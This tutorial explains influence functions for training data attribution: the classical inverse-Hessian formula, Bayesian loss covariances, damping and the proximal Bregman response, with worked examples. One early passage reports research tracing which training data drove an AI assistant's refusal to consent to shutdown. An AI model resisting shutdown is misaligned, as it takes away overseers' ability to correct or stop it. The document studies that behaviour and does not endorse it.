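# Damped influence functions and Bayesian loss covariances

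## Reweighting a training example: the background

An influence function estimates how a trained model would respond to a small change in the weight of one of its training examples. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to study how far an estimate depends on single observations, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017. It is now one of the main tools of training data attribution, which tries to trace a model's behaviour back to its data. The basic question is how the model's loss on an example j, a number measuring its error there, would change if a training example i had counted a little more in training or had been absent. Example j may or may not be in the training set.

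Retraining the model without i would give a direct answer, but a full attribution needs one retraining per training example, which Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, call infeasible for large language models. Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation on the trained model. The classical calculation uses the curvature of the loss around a single minimum. A newer, Bayesian calculation measures how the two losses vary together across a probability distribution over parameters. The two calculations describe a trained model quite differently, but under some conditions they give nearly the same number.

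### Why people ask

One reason to estimate the effect of reweighting a training example is to find out where a model's behaviour came from. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) looked for the training sequences that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top sequences shared short strings of words with the dialogue but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. This is evidence, but not proof, that the larger model was drawing on a theme and the smaller one on surface wording.

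Influence scores can also help find wrong labels. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, trained a small network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s after relabelling a fifth of the 9s as 4s. They computed each training image's average influence on the test images the network got wrong. At a suitable threshold, the method flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.40% of the correct ones.

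A third use is to check whether a conclusion depends on a few data points. Chatbot Arena ranks language models using people's votes between pairs of answers. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used an influence-based method to choose votes to drop, and found that dropping 2 of 57,477 changed which model ranked first. They recomputed the ranking without those votes, so the finding does not depend on the approximation used to choose them.

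Attribution works less well for steering large models. In July 2026 Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, ranked 25,000 fine-tuning documents by their estimated contribution to behaviours such as validating a user's feelings, removed the top 10% and retrained. For most behaviours this did no better than removing documents at random, whichever attribution method they used; refusal of harmful requests was the exception. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, got weak and inconsistent effects from doubling or deleting the most influential 2.5% of training examples for four language models, although rewriting the responses in those examples changed the models' behaviour strongly. Both experiments made large changes to the data, whereas an influence function is a slope, which is accurate only for very small changes.

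### Losses, weights and curvature

A model with a single parameter is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. Suppose that the parameter w is a number that should lie as close as possible to three observations: 1, 2 and 6. Let the loss of example i be half the squared distance,

l_i(w) = ½ (w − x_i)²,

where x_i is the observation. Plotted against w, each example loss is a parabola that touches zero at its own observation. The total loss L(w) is the sum of the three, a steeper parabola whose lowest point is at the average, 3. This lowest point is the trained parameter, written w*.

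The data weight v_i multiplies example i's term in that sum. It is normally 1. Setting it to 0 removes the example, and setting it to 2 has the same effect as adding a second copy. In this model the minimum is the weighted average of the observations, so raising the weight of the observation 6 from 1 to 1.1 moves the minimum from 3 to about 3.1. At weight 1, the minimum moves at a rate of exactly one unit of w per unit of weight.

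Following that slope down to weight 0 predicts that removing the 6 would bring w to 2. The true answer is 1.5, the average of 1 and 2, so the straight line gets the direction of the change right but underestimates its size. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) notes that influence functions often significantly underestimate the effect of removal, especially in models with many parameters.

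The gradient of a loss is its slope at a given w. At w* = 3, the loss on the observation 6 has gradient −3, since moving right would reduce it, while the losses on 1 and 2 have gradients 2 and 1. The three gradients add up to zero, as they must at a minimum. Extra weight on the 6 makes the sum negative at w = 3, so the minimum moves to the right. With many parameters, the gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter.

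The distance w moves before the balance returns depends on the curvature of the total loss, which is the rate at which the loss's slope changes. In one dimension, this is the second derivative. Each observation here contributes 1 to the curvature, for a total of 3, and dividing the pull of 3 by this total gives the slope of one unit found above. With d parameters, the second derivatives form a d-by-d matrix, the Hessian H, because the slope along one parameter can change when another parameter moves.

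Any Hessian comes with a set of perpendicular directions in parameter space, its eigenvectors, along which its curvature reduces to the one-parameter case. The curvature along such a direction is the eigenvalue. A large eigenvalue corresponds to a narrow parabola and a small one to a wide, shallow parabola. If the eigenvalue is zero the direction is flat, and the simplest picture is a horizontal line. (The curve w⁴ also has zero second derivative at its lowest point, although it does rise on either side, so a zero eigenvalue only rules out curvature of the parabolic kind.)

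Flat directions arise easily. If w in the example is replaced by the sum of two parameters, w₁ + w₂, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves every loss unchanged, so there is a line of minima and no single w* to track. The classical formula in effect divides by the curvature in each direction, so here it divides by zero. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, treat this as normal for neural networks. Grosse and colleagues add that developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and away from a minimum some eigenvalues can be negative. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive number to every eigenvalue before inverting.

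### Sums and means

Here L is always the sum of the n example losses, so H grows in proportion to n. In the one-parameter model, H is 3 with three observations and 3,000 with three thousand. Kreer and colleagues also use the sum. Many others, including Grosse and colleagues and Zhu and Cangelosi (*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, 2025), divide the loss by n and use the mean-loss Hessian H/n, which stays at 1 in the one-parameter model for any number of observations.

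Dividing by n does not move the minimum, and it matters mainly because of damping. With 50,000 training examples, adding a damping value of 0.01 to H/n has the same effect as adding 500 to H. Adding 0.01 to H instead has the same effect as adding 0.0000002 to H/n, which is negligible for many purposes. A damping value therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which matrix it is added to. Here λ is a number added to H/n, as in Grosse and colleagues' work, and γ is a number added to H, as in Kreer and colleagues'. The two describe the same damping when λ = γ/n.

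The scale of the weights also differs. With a mean loss, it is usual to add a small multiple ε of example i's loss to the average, so removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n. With a summed loss, removing it changes v_i by −1. Scores per unit of ε are therefore n times as large as scores per unit of v_i, but both give the same ranking of examples and the same predicted effect of removing one.

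### Posteriors, for readers new to them

Bayesian statistics describes uncertainty about a model's parameters w with a probability distribution. The prior, φ(w), gives the plausibility of each w before any data arrive. The likelihood is the probability that a model with parameters w assigns to the data. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total probability is 1 gives the posterior, which is the plausibility of each w after seeing the data.

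Losses enter through a logarithm. If l_i(w) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to example i, as it is for the standard training loss of a language model, then multiplying the probabilities of independent examples amounts to adding their losses, and

posterior(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)) φ(w),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The L in this expression has to be the sum. With the mean in its place, fifty thousand examples would carry no more evidence than one.

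Half the squared distance is, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of a bell curve with variance 1. If the prior favours no value of w over another, the posterior in the running example is also a bell curve, centred at 3 with variance 1/3, the inverse of the curvature. Values of w near 3 are therefore plausible, and a value of 6 is very unlikely. With three thousand observations, the variance would shrink to 1/3,000.

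An inverse temperature β multiplies the whole loss, so the posterior becomes proportional to exp(−βL(w)) φ(w), the form given in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026). At β = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. A smaller β spreads the distribution out. In the example, β = ½ doubles the variance to 2/3. Changing β is equivalent to changing all the data weights together, whereas v_i changes only one. Kreer and colleagues include β for a practical reason: the amount of evidence a network effectively absorbs during training need not equal the number of examples n. They tune nβ as a single setting.

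Covariance measures whether two quantities move together. To compute it for two losses, we draw many values of w from the posterior and record both losses at each draw. We then multiply the two losses' deviations from their averages at each draw, and the covariance is the average of these products. In the example, most draws above 3 have a below-average loss on the observation 6 and an above-average loss on the observation 1, and most draws below 3 show the reverse, so the covariance of these two losses is negative. The losses on 1 and 2 mostly rise and fall together, so their covariance is positive.

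Developers rarely train neural networks by Bayesian inference. They use an optimizer, which returns one set of parameters, w*, and no distribution. The Bayesian approach still applies, because the expression exp(−L(w)) φ(w) requires only the losses, which anyone can compute at any w, regardless of how the network was trained. Many other parameter settings would fit the training data about as well as w* does, and the posterior assigns weights to them. Kreer and colleagues replace the prior with a bell curve centred on w*, so that the distribution covers the neighbourhood of one ordinarily trained model rather than the space of all possible networks.

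Averaging over a posterior is a modelling choice. The posterior generally differs from the distribution of models that a developer would get by repeating the training run with new random seeds, which also depends on the optimizer and the order of the data. Averaging over parameters still has some merit. Sindlinger and colleagues point to earlier findings that the measured effect of leaving out one example is highly sensitive to randomness in retraining, so the movement of a single minimum may be a less reliable target than it seems.

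### Two targets

The classical influence function and the Bayesian one are thus derivatives of different things. Write w*(v) for the minimum of the weighted total loss, and E_v for an average over the posterior built from that weighted loss. With all weights at 1, the two definitions are:

- classical influence of i on j: the derivative of l_j(w*(v)) with respect to v_i;
- Bayesian influence of i on j: the derivative of E_v[l_j(w)] with respect to v_i.

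The classical derivative is minus the product of two gradients and the inverse Hessian, and the Bayesian derivative is minus the posterior covariance of the two losses.

For the three observations, let i be the observation 6 and j the observation 1. More weight on the 6 moves the minimum away from 1, and the classical influence is 2. The Bayesian influence is 2 − 1/18, or about 1.94. The extra weight shifts the posterior's bell curve towards 6, which accounts for the 2. It also makes the curve slightly narrower, which lowers the average loss on every observation a little and accounts for the 1/18.

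A positive influence means that more weight on i raises the loss on j, and a negative influence means that it lowers that loss, so i helps the model with j. For instance, the observation 1 has a classical influence of −2/3 on the observation 2, because more weight on 1 pulls w down from 3 towards both of them. Zhu and Cangelosi use the same signs, as do Jørgensen and colleagues, whose false labels stood out by their large positive scores. In the opposite convention, which is also common, helpful examples have positive scores. Sindlinger and colleagues follow it by leaving out the minus sign, and *TICDA* (2026) defines a positive score as one where more weight reduces the loss. Luo and colleagues keep the minus sign but measure influence on a log-likelihood, which goes up when the loss goes down.

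## The classical influence function

The classical influence function takes four short steps to derive. Each step relies on an assumption, and several of these assumptions fail for neural networks.

### Deriving the formula

At the minimum w*(v) of the weighted total loss, Σ_k v_k l_k(w), the slope is zero in every direction, so

Σ_k v_k ∇l_k(w*(v)) = 0,

where ∇ stands for the gradient. This stationarity condition consists of d equations, one per parameter, and it holds at the minimum whatever the weights are. If one weight changes, w* has to move in such a way that the equations stay true.

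For most models we can't solve these equations for w*, but the implicit function theorem can still show that w* varies smoothly with the weights. Suppose that w* satisfies the equations when all weights are 1, the left-hand side has continuous derivatives nearby, and the matrix of its derivatives with respect to w is invertible at w*. Then for weights close enough to 1, there is exactly one solution near w*, and it changes smoothly with the weights. This matrix is the Hessian H of the total loss, because the derivative of a sum of gradients is a sum of second derivatives.

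The next step is to differentiate the stationarity condition with respect to v_i. This weight has two effects on the left-hand side. It multiplies ∇l_i directly, and it also moves w*, which changes every gradient in the sum. Since the total stays at zero, the two effects cancel:

∇l_i(w*) + H (dw*/dv_i) = 0.

Multiplying by the inverse Hessian gives the parameter shift per unit of weight:

dw*/dv_i = −H⁻¹ ∇l_i(w*).

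As with a single parameter, the shift is the example's pull divided by the curvature, now in each direction separately.

The last step is the chain rule. Let φ(w) be any differentiable quantity that depends on the parameters, such as the loss on a test example, an output of the network or a single parameter. Its rate of change is its own gradient multiplied by the parameter shift:

IF(i, φ) = −∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇l_i(w*).

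Setting φ = l_j gives the influence of example i on example j. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses the same formula with the mean-loss Hessian H/n in place of H.

Swapping i and j leaves the influence unchanged because H is symmetric. When all eigenvalues of H are positive, the influence of an example on its own loss can't be positive, so removing a training example should raise the loss on it. The tutorial *Influence Functions and the Hessian Estimation* adds that the model's output on that example may increase or decrease.

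The inverse Hessian can change the sign of a score as well as its size. Koh and Liang showed this with a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so when they left H⁻¹ out of the formula, every training image of a 7 seemed to help with a test image of a 7, and every 1 seemed to harm it. When they included H⁻¹, many of the harmful images were 7s.

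### What each step assumes

| Assumption | Where it enters |
|---|---|
| w* is a stationary point of the total loss | The condition that the derivation differentiates |
| The losses have continuous second derivatives near w* | The implicit function theorem, and the existence of H |
| H is invertible | The theorem again, and the solution for dw*/dv_i |
| φ has a gradient at w* | The chain rule |
| The change in weight is infinitesimal | Any use of the slope to predict a removal |

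Most presentations also assume that the total loss is strictly convex, which roughly means that it curves upwards everywhere. The derivation doesn't need this, since the implicit function theorem concerns only the neighbourhood of w*. Convexity matters for the interpretation because a strictly convex loss has at most one minimum, so a fresh training run would also end at w*(v). If the loss has several minima, the slope is still correct for the nearest one (provided that H is invertible there), but a fresh run may end at another.

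The stationarity assumption does more work than it may seem to. Suppose that training stopped early, at a point where the total loss still has a gradient g. If example i's weight then changes by a small amount δ, the distance to the new minimum is, to leading order,

−H⁻¹ (g + δ ∇l_i).

The part that contains g comes from unfinished training and would be there no matter which example was reweighted. The influence function leaves it out and keeps only the other part. At a true minimum g is zero, so leaving it out changes nothing, but away from a minimum the formula's result can differ greatly from that of actual retraining.

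### Estimating a mean

The simplest check on the formula is the earlier one-parameter model, now with n observations y_1, …, y_n, so that l_i(w) = ½ (y_i − w)² and H = n. Write r_i = y_i − w* for the residual, the distance of observation i from the mean. The gradient of l_i at w* is −r_i, and the formula becomes

IF(i, l_j) = −r_i r_j / n.

Observations on the same side of the mean therefore help each other, and observations on opposite sides harm each other.

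With ten observations, r_i = 1 and r_j = 2, the influence is −0.2. Removing i changes its weight by −1, so the loss on j should rise by 0.2, from 2 to 2.2. Actually refitting without i lowers the mean by r_i/(n − 1) = 1/9, and the loss on j becomes ½ (2 + 1/9)², or about 2.228, a rise of 0.228.

The slope is exact, and the error comes from extrapolating it over a whole unit of weight. As the weight of i falls from 1 to 0, the curvature of the total loss falls from 10 to 9, so the mean moves by 1/9 instead of 1/10. This difference accounts for 0.022 of the 0.028 gap. The other 0.006 arises because the loss on j is a parabola, which gets steeper as w moves away from y_j.

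With a hundred observations and the same two residuals, the formula predicts a rise of 0.020 in the loss on j and refitting gives 0.02025, so the gap shrinks from 14% of the prediction to 1.3%. Lowering the weight of i from 1 to 0.9 among the original ten observations also raises the loss on j by 0.02025, because this also removes one hundredth of the total weight. In this model, the formula's accuracy depends on the share of the total weight that changes, and adding data is only one way to reduce that share.

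The error also depends on whether an example is added or removed. As Grosse and colleagues note, a first-order approximation treats these changes as having equal and opposite effects. In the model with ten observations, the formula predicts that adding a second copy of i would lower the loss on j by 0.2 and that removing i would raise it by the same amount. The loss actually falls by 0.178 when the copy is added and rises by 0.228 when i is removed.

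### Influences sum to zero

At a minimum the gradients of the n training losses add up to zero. The influence of example i on φ is a fixed linear function of ∇l_i, so the influences add up to zero as well:

Σ_i IF(i, φ) = −∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ_i ∇l_i(w*) = 0.

This holds for every φ, including the loss on a test example outside the training set. For the observations 1, 2 and 6, whose mean is 3, their influences on the loss of the observation 1 are −4/3, −2/3 and 2, respectively.

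Even a good training set therefore can't consist entirely of helpful examples. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor multiplies the total loss by that factor and leaves the minimizing parameters unchanged, so upweighting an example can help only by increasing its share of the total weight. A positive score means that an example is worse for φ than the training set as a whole, not necessarily that it is bad data.

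The slopes sum to zero, but the effects of actual removals need not. For example, removing each of the observations 1, 2 and 6 on its own changes the loss on the observation 1 by 2.5, 1.125 and −1.875, which add up to 1.75.

A penalty on large parameters, which developers often add to the loss, can also prevent the influences from cancelling. If the penalty is a separate term, the example gradients balance the penalty's gradient instead of summing to zero. Koh and Liang include such terms in the individual losses, which restores the cancellation. Early stopping prevents it too. The influences then sum to the first-order change in φ that one Newton step (a jump to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation) would produce, so a large sum suggests that much of the training was left undone.

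### Origins in statistics

Several lines of statistical work led to this derivative. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Jaeckel, 1972), a Bell Laboratories memorandum, started from the jackknife, which recomputes an estimate n times, leaving out a different observation each time. The spread of the n results indicates the estimate's variance, and their average helps correct its bias. Jaeckel proposed giving each observation in turn "only slightly less weight than the others" and taking the limit as the reduction went to zero.

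Jaeckel obtained the parameter shift for a one-parameter estimate that solves a weighted equation. The shift is the negative of the observation's own term in the equation, divided by the sum of the derivatives of all the terms. If the terms are gradients of losses, this is the one-parameter case of −H⁻¹ ∇l_i. His variance estimate, on the scale of the weights v_i, is the sum of the squared influences on the estimate. For a mean, this is Σ r_i²/n², which is close to the textbook formula.

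Jaeckel also proved the zero-sum property, using the fact that multiplying all the weights by the same constant doesn't change the estimate. Because of this property, the first-order terms cancel when he averages the n leave-one-out estimates, leaving mostly the second-order term, from which he estimates the bias. The second-order term also explains most of the error in the worked example above. With ten observations, including it raises the prediction from 0.2 to 0.225, close to the true 0.228.

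The word "influence" comes from Frank Hampel, whom Jaeckel credits with defining an "influence curve" in 1968. The curve gives, for each point x, the effect on an estimate of adding a small amount of probability at x, whether or not the data contain an observation there. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator and used it to study robustness, meaning how well an estimator withstands small departures from its assumptions. For the mean, the curve is the straight line x − w*, which is unbounded, so a single extreme observation can move the mean arbitrarily far.

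Deletion diagnostics measure the effect of removing an observation entirely. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how far the fitted coefficients move when one data point is dropped, relative to the uncertainty in those coefficients. In linear regression, an algebraic identity gives the exact shift in the coefficients from the original fit, without a new regression for each point. This shift equals the one the influence function predicts, divided by 1 − h_i, where h_i, now known as the leverage of the point, depends only on its inputs and those of the other points.

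For a mean, every leverage is 1/n, and Cook's factor turns the predicted shift r_i/n into the true shift r_i/(n − 1). With three observations the leverage is 1/3, so a predicted shift of 1 becomes 1.5. The leverages in a regression add up to the number of parameters, so their average is that number divided by n. This gives a reason, at least for linear models, why influence functions underestimate the effects of removals more severely when a model has many parameters.

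By Cook's measure, a point can also be influential even if the model doesn't fit it badly. In a standard data set that relates employment to six economic variables from 1947 to 1962, 1956 had the largest residual relative to its standard error, but 1951 was the most influential year. Removing it would move the estimate to the edge of its 35% confidence region.

Statisticians still use the derivative for its original purpose. For example, *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019) uses a linear approximation in the data weights instead of the repeated refits that cross-validation and the bootstrap use to assess a model's error and variability.

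### Neural networks

Early work on influence functions mostly dealt with small data sets. Koh and Liang cite a 1980 example with 24 observations and ten parameters. To apply the formula to larger models, they used approximations that avoid computing the full inverse Hessian. They also tested whether the formula still works when its assumptions fail.

They began with a case in which the assumptions hold, a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For one misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest scores and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in the test image's loss matched closely. Removing one of 55,000 images is a small change, and the training loss, which included a penalty on large parameters, has only one minimum.

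Their neural network was a harder test. It had 2,616 parameters and had not converged after 500,000 training steps. Its Hessian was not positive definite (some eigenvalues were zero or negative), so they added a damping term of 0.01. Across the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. This is encouraging, but the test was easier than it may sound. The network was tiny and used smooth activation functions, and retraining started from the already trained parameters, which made it less likely to end in a distant minimum.

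Smoothness is a separate problem, because many networks use activation functions with a kink, where the second derivative doesn't exist. Koh and Liang studied the effect of a kink in a simpler model, a linear classifier with the hinge loss, which is zero for examples that the model classifies with enough margin and rises linearly for the rest. Its second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, so it doesn't depend on how close an example is to the kink. Influence scores computed with this derivative greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples. When Koh and Liang smoothed the kink for the influence calculation but not for training, the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of actual retraining, so a lack of smoothness may be fairly easy to fix.

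The failures of uniqueness and convergence are more serious. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the discrepancy between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

1. Retraining from random parameters can end at a different minimum from retraining that starts at w*. A network with more parameters than training examples typically has many minima, and which one it reaches depends on where it started.
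2. Damping changes the problem, because it holds the parameters near their trained values.
3. The network had not converged, so some of the change after retraining comes from the additional training.
4. The influence function replaces a curved response with a straight line.
5. Software only approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

Bae and colleagues measured these parts on tasks that ranged from regression to language modelling. The first three accounted for most of the discrepancy, and for most networks the last two were at least ten times smaller. The fourth part was the only error in the worked example of the mean. In a neural network it is usually minor, so a better approximation to the curve would do little to bring the estimates closer to the results of retraining.

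They don't regard the first three parts as errors. They consider the influence function arguably more useful than retraining in one respect, because someone who wants to know what a training example contributed has little interest in the effect of training for longer. In their experiments, the estimates closely matched the effect of removing an example while keeping the network's parameters and predictions close to those of the trained model. A developer can't rely on the same agreement when predicting the result of a fresh training run without the example.

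## What damping does to an influence estimate

Bae and colleagues identified five sources of discrepancy, and damping is the one that a practitioner sets directly, with a single number. Its original purpose was to make the Hessian invertible, but it also changes the estimate, often by a large factor, and can reverse the sign of a score.

### A filter on curvature

Damping acts separately on each eigenvector of the Hessian. Let h_k be the eigenvalues of the mean-loss Hessian H/n, and let a_k and b_k be the components of ∇φ and ∇l_i along the corresponding eigenvectors. The classical influence is then a sum with one term per direction:

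IF(i, φ) = −(1/n) Σ_k a_k b_k / h_k.

Adding λ to H/n raises every eigenvalue by λ and leaves the eigenvectors as they were, so the damped influence function is

IF_λ(i, φ) = −(1/n) Σ_k a_k b_k / (h_k + λ).

Suppose a model has two parameters, the eigenvalues are 10 and 0.01, and all the gradient components equal 1. The size of the score, apart from the factor 1/n, is then the sum of the two factors 1/(h + λ):

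| λ | Factor for h = 10 | Factor for h = 0.01 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 100.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 0.0091 | 0.0100 | 0.0191 |

Without damping, the shallow direction accounts for 99.9% of the score. A λ of 0.1 reduces the steep direction's contribution by 1% and the shallow direction's by 91%. Damping multiplies each direction's contribution by h/(h + λ), where h is the curvature in that direction. This factor is near 1 when h is far above λ, one half when h = λ, and near zero when h is far below λ.

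A λ of 100 exceeds both eigenvalues, so both factors are close to 1/100. The score is then nearly the plain dot product of the two gradients, divided by λ. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) also note in *Steering by Influence* that influence reduces to gradient similarity as λ grows without bound. Dividing all scores by the same number doesn't affect their ranking, so very strong damping amounts to leaving out the Hessian. In Koh and Liang's digit classifier, leaving it out made harmful images look helpful.

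Damping can also turn a harmful example into a helpful one. Suppose the gradient of φ is the same as before, but the training example's gradient has components 3 in the steep direction and −1 in the shallow one. The score, again omitting the factor 1/n, is 99.7 without damping and −0.017 at λ = 100. It changes sign near λ = 5, where the contributions from the two directions cancel. Two people who use different values of λ can therefore disagree about whether an example helps or harms, even if both compute the formula correctly.

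Exactly flat directions may cause less trouble than expected. In the earlier model with w₁ + w₂ in place of w, every gradient has a zero component along the flat direction, so that direction contributes nothing at any positive λ. As λ shrinks to zero, the damped influence of observation 6 on observation 1 approaches 2, the same value as in the one-parameter model. The choice of λ matters most for nearly flat directions, where the gradient components are small but dividing by h magnifies them.

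Damping can increase the magnitude of the factor when an eigenvalue is negative. If h = −0.05, the undamped factor is −20. A λ of 0.06 changes it to 100, and a λ closer to 0.05 makes its magnitude even larger. To avoid this, the user has to either choose a λ well above the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue or replace the Hessian with a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues.

### A penalty centred on the trained parameters

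The damped formula is also the exact answer to a slightly different problem. Suppose that we retrain with new data weights but add a cost for moving away from w*:

Σ_k v_k l_k(w) + (nλ/2) ‖w − w*‖²,

where ‖w − w*‖ is the ordinary distance between two parameter settings. The coefficient nλ is the γ introduced earlier, and the penalty has the same quadratic form as the bell curve that Kreer and colleagues centre on w*. With all the weights at 1, w* is still a minimum, because the total loss and the penalty both have zero slope there. The penalty adds nλ to the curvature in every direction. The derivation of the classical formula then goes through as before, with one change to the matrix:

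dw/dv_i = −(H + nλI)⁻¹ ∇l_i(w*),

where I is the identity matrix. Bae and colleagues proposed this reading for neural networks in 2022. They call the penalized problem "proximal" because its solution stays near the starting point. The result involves no approximation beyond the use of a slope, but w* does have to be a stationary point.

For the observations 1, 2 and 6, removing the 6 moves the minimum from 3 to 1.5, whereas the undamped slope predicts 2. With λ = 1, the penalty's coefficient is 3, and removing the 6 moves the penalized minimum only to 2.4, whereas the damped slope predicts 2.5. Damping reduces the linear approximation's error in predicting the corresponding minimum from 0.5 to 0.1, but it increases the prediction's distance from the result of retraining without the penalty from 0.5 to 1.

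Weight decay, a common addition to the training loss, is a similar penalty, but it is a multiple of ‖w‖² and so is centred at zero. With the same coefficient of 3, it moves the minimum of the running example from 3 to 1.5 before we reweight any observation. Damping and weight decay both give a curvature of 6, but the gradients differ because weight decay has moved the minimum. The gradient for the observation 6 has magnitude 4.5 at the new minimum instead of 3, so the parameter shifts by 0.75 per unit of weight instead of 0.5.

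Weight decay, unlike damping, is part of training, so a developer who retrains without an example applies it again. Bae and colleagues saw this difference when they varied the two separately on a small digit classifier. Stronger weight decay reduced all five parts of the gap between influence estimates and retraining. Stronger damping reduced the errors from the solver and the linear approximation but increased the part due to damping itself. A model can have both, as their image networks did, with weight decay of 0.0005 and damping of 0.001. The Hessian then already includes the weight decay, and damping is added to it.

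### The likeness to early stopping

A short training run has nearly the same effect as damping. Start at w*, change the weight of example i slightly, and take T steps of gradient descent with step size η on the mean loss. In a direction with curvature h, each step reduces the remaining distance to the new minimum by the factor 1 − ηh. After T steps, the parameters have therefore moved as if the formula contained

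[1 − (1 − ηh)^T] / h

in place of 1/h. In steep directions the run has time to finish, so this is close to 1/h. In very shallow directions it is close to ηT, however small h may be. Damping has a ceiling of 1/λ in the same place, which suggests the correspondence λ ≈ 1/(ηT).

For example, 1,000 steps of size 0.01 correspond to λ = 0.1. For the eigenvalues 10 and 0.01, those steps give factors of 0.1 and 9.5, while damping gives 0.099 and 9.1. The factors differ more at intermediate curvatures such as h = 0.1, where the steps give 6.3 and damping gives 5.

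Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, build an estimator on this kind of short run. They take gradient steps from the trained parameters, once with an example weighted slightly up and once with it weighted slightly down, and compare the resulting models. On a digit classifier with 110,000 parameters, the estimator's accuracy rose sharply over roughly the first 200 steps, then levelled off. At the most reliable step size, 0.03, stopping after 200 steps is equivalent to adding about 0.17 to any damping the method already uses.

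Some programs that compute influence functions approximate the inverse Hessian by summing a series, which is equivalent to gradient descent on a quadratic. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping such a program after J steps of size α adds an implicit damping of about 1/(αJ). If a user sets λ to 0.0001 but stops after 1,000 steps of size 0.01, the effective damping is about 0.1, a thousand times the stated value. Published values of λ can therefore be misleading unless the program ran to convergence.

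### How large the damping gap is

To measure the five parts of the discrepancy, Bae and colleagues trained a network and picked 20 training examples at random. For each example, they left it out and retrained the network from the original random start, then from the trained parameters, then with the quadratic penalty. Next they corrected for unfinished training, replaced the curved response with a straight line, and ran the usual influence software. Each procedure differs from the previous one in a single respect, so the size of each part is the average distance between the outputs of two successive networks on the training data.

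| Model and data | Different start | Damping | Unfinished training | Straight line | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small classifier, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| AlexNet, digits | 13.40 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
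| Two-layer transformer, text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

(AlexNet and ResNet-20 are image classifiers, an autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, and the transformer is a small language model.)

Among the neural networks in the table, damping accounts for between almost none and nearly a third of the summed discrepancy. Absolute sizes can't be compared across rows because the networks' outputs have different scales. The sum is only an upper bound on the total gap, because successive changes can partly cancel. The damping column also depends on λ, which was 0.01 for the transformer and 0.001 for the other models.

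### The proximal Bregman response function

The penalty alone doesn't deal with unfinished training. If training stopped at a point w_s where the loss still has a slope, the penalized loss has the same slope there, so its minimum lies elsewhere. Bae and colleagues therefore replaced the training loss with a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the network's predictions have moved. For each example, it is the amount by which the loss at the new output exceeds its tangent line drawn at the old output.

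For squared error, the divergence is half the squared distance between the new and old predictions, and it doesn't depend on the true label. For cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, minimizing the divergence is equivalent to training on the trained network's own predicted probabilities instead of the labels. If the loss is convex in the network's output, as both of these are, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the predictions haven't changed. The trained parameters therefore exactly minimize the new objective, no matter how early training stopped.

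The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the parameters that minimize

(1/n) Σ_k D_k(w, w_s) + ε l_i(w) + (λ/2) ‖w − w_s‖²,

where D_k is the divergence for training example k and ε is the extra weight on example i. Setting ε to −1/n corresponds to removing the example. In effect, the PBRF describes a model that has forgotten one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters as close as possible to what they were.

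Its derivative at ε = 0 is a damped influence function with the Gauss-Newton matrix G in place of H/n. A network's loss can curve because the loss curves as a function of the output or because the output curves as a function of the parameters. G includes only the first kind of curvature. Suppose a network with a single parameter outputs w², the correct answer is 4, and training stopped at w = 1. The loss ½(w² − 4)² has curvature −2 at that point, so dividing by it would give the influence the wrong sign. G is 4, which is also the curvature of the divergence ½(w² − 1)² at w = 1.

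G has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the output, so any positive λ makes the damped matrix invertible. G is exact for the PBRF, as Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One*, although practitioners usually describe it as an approximation to the Hessian. The second kind of curvature enters the divergence only in proportion to how much the loss's slope has changed since training stopped, and that change is zero at w_s. Bae and colleagues derived the link earlier for linear models. *Groups Don't Move as One* and a survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), both give derivations that also cover nonlinear networks with smooth outputs.

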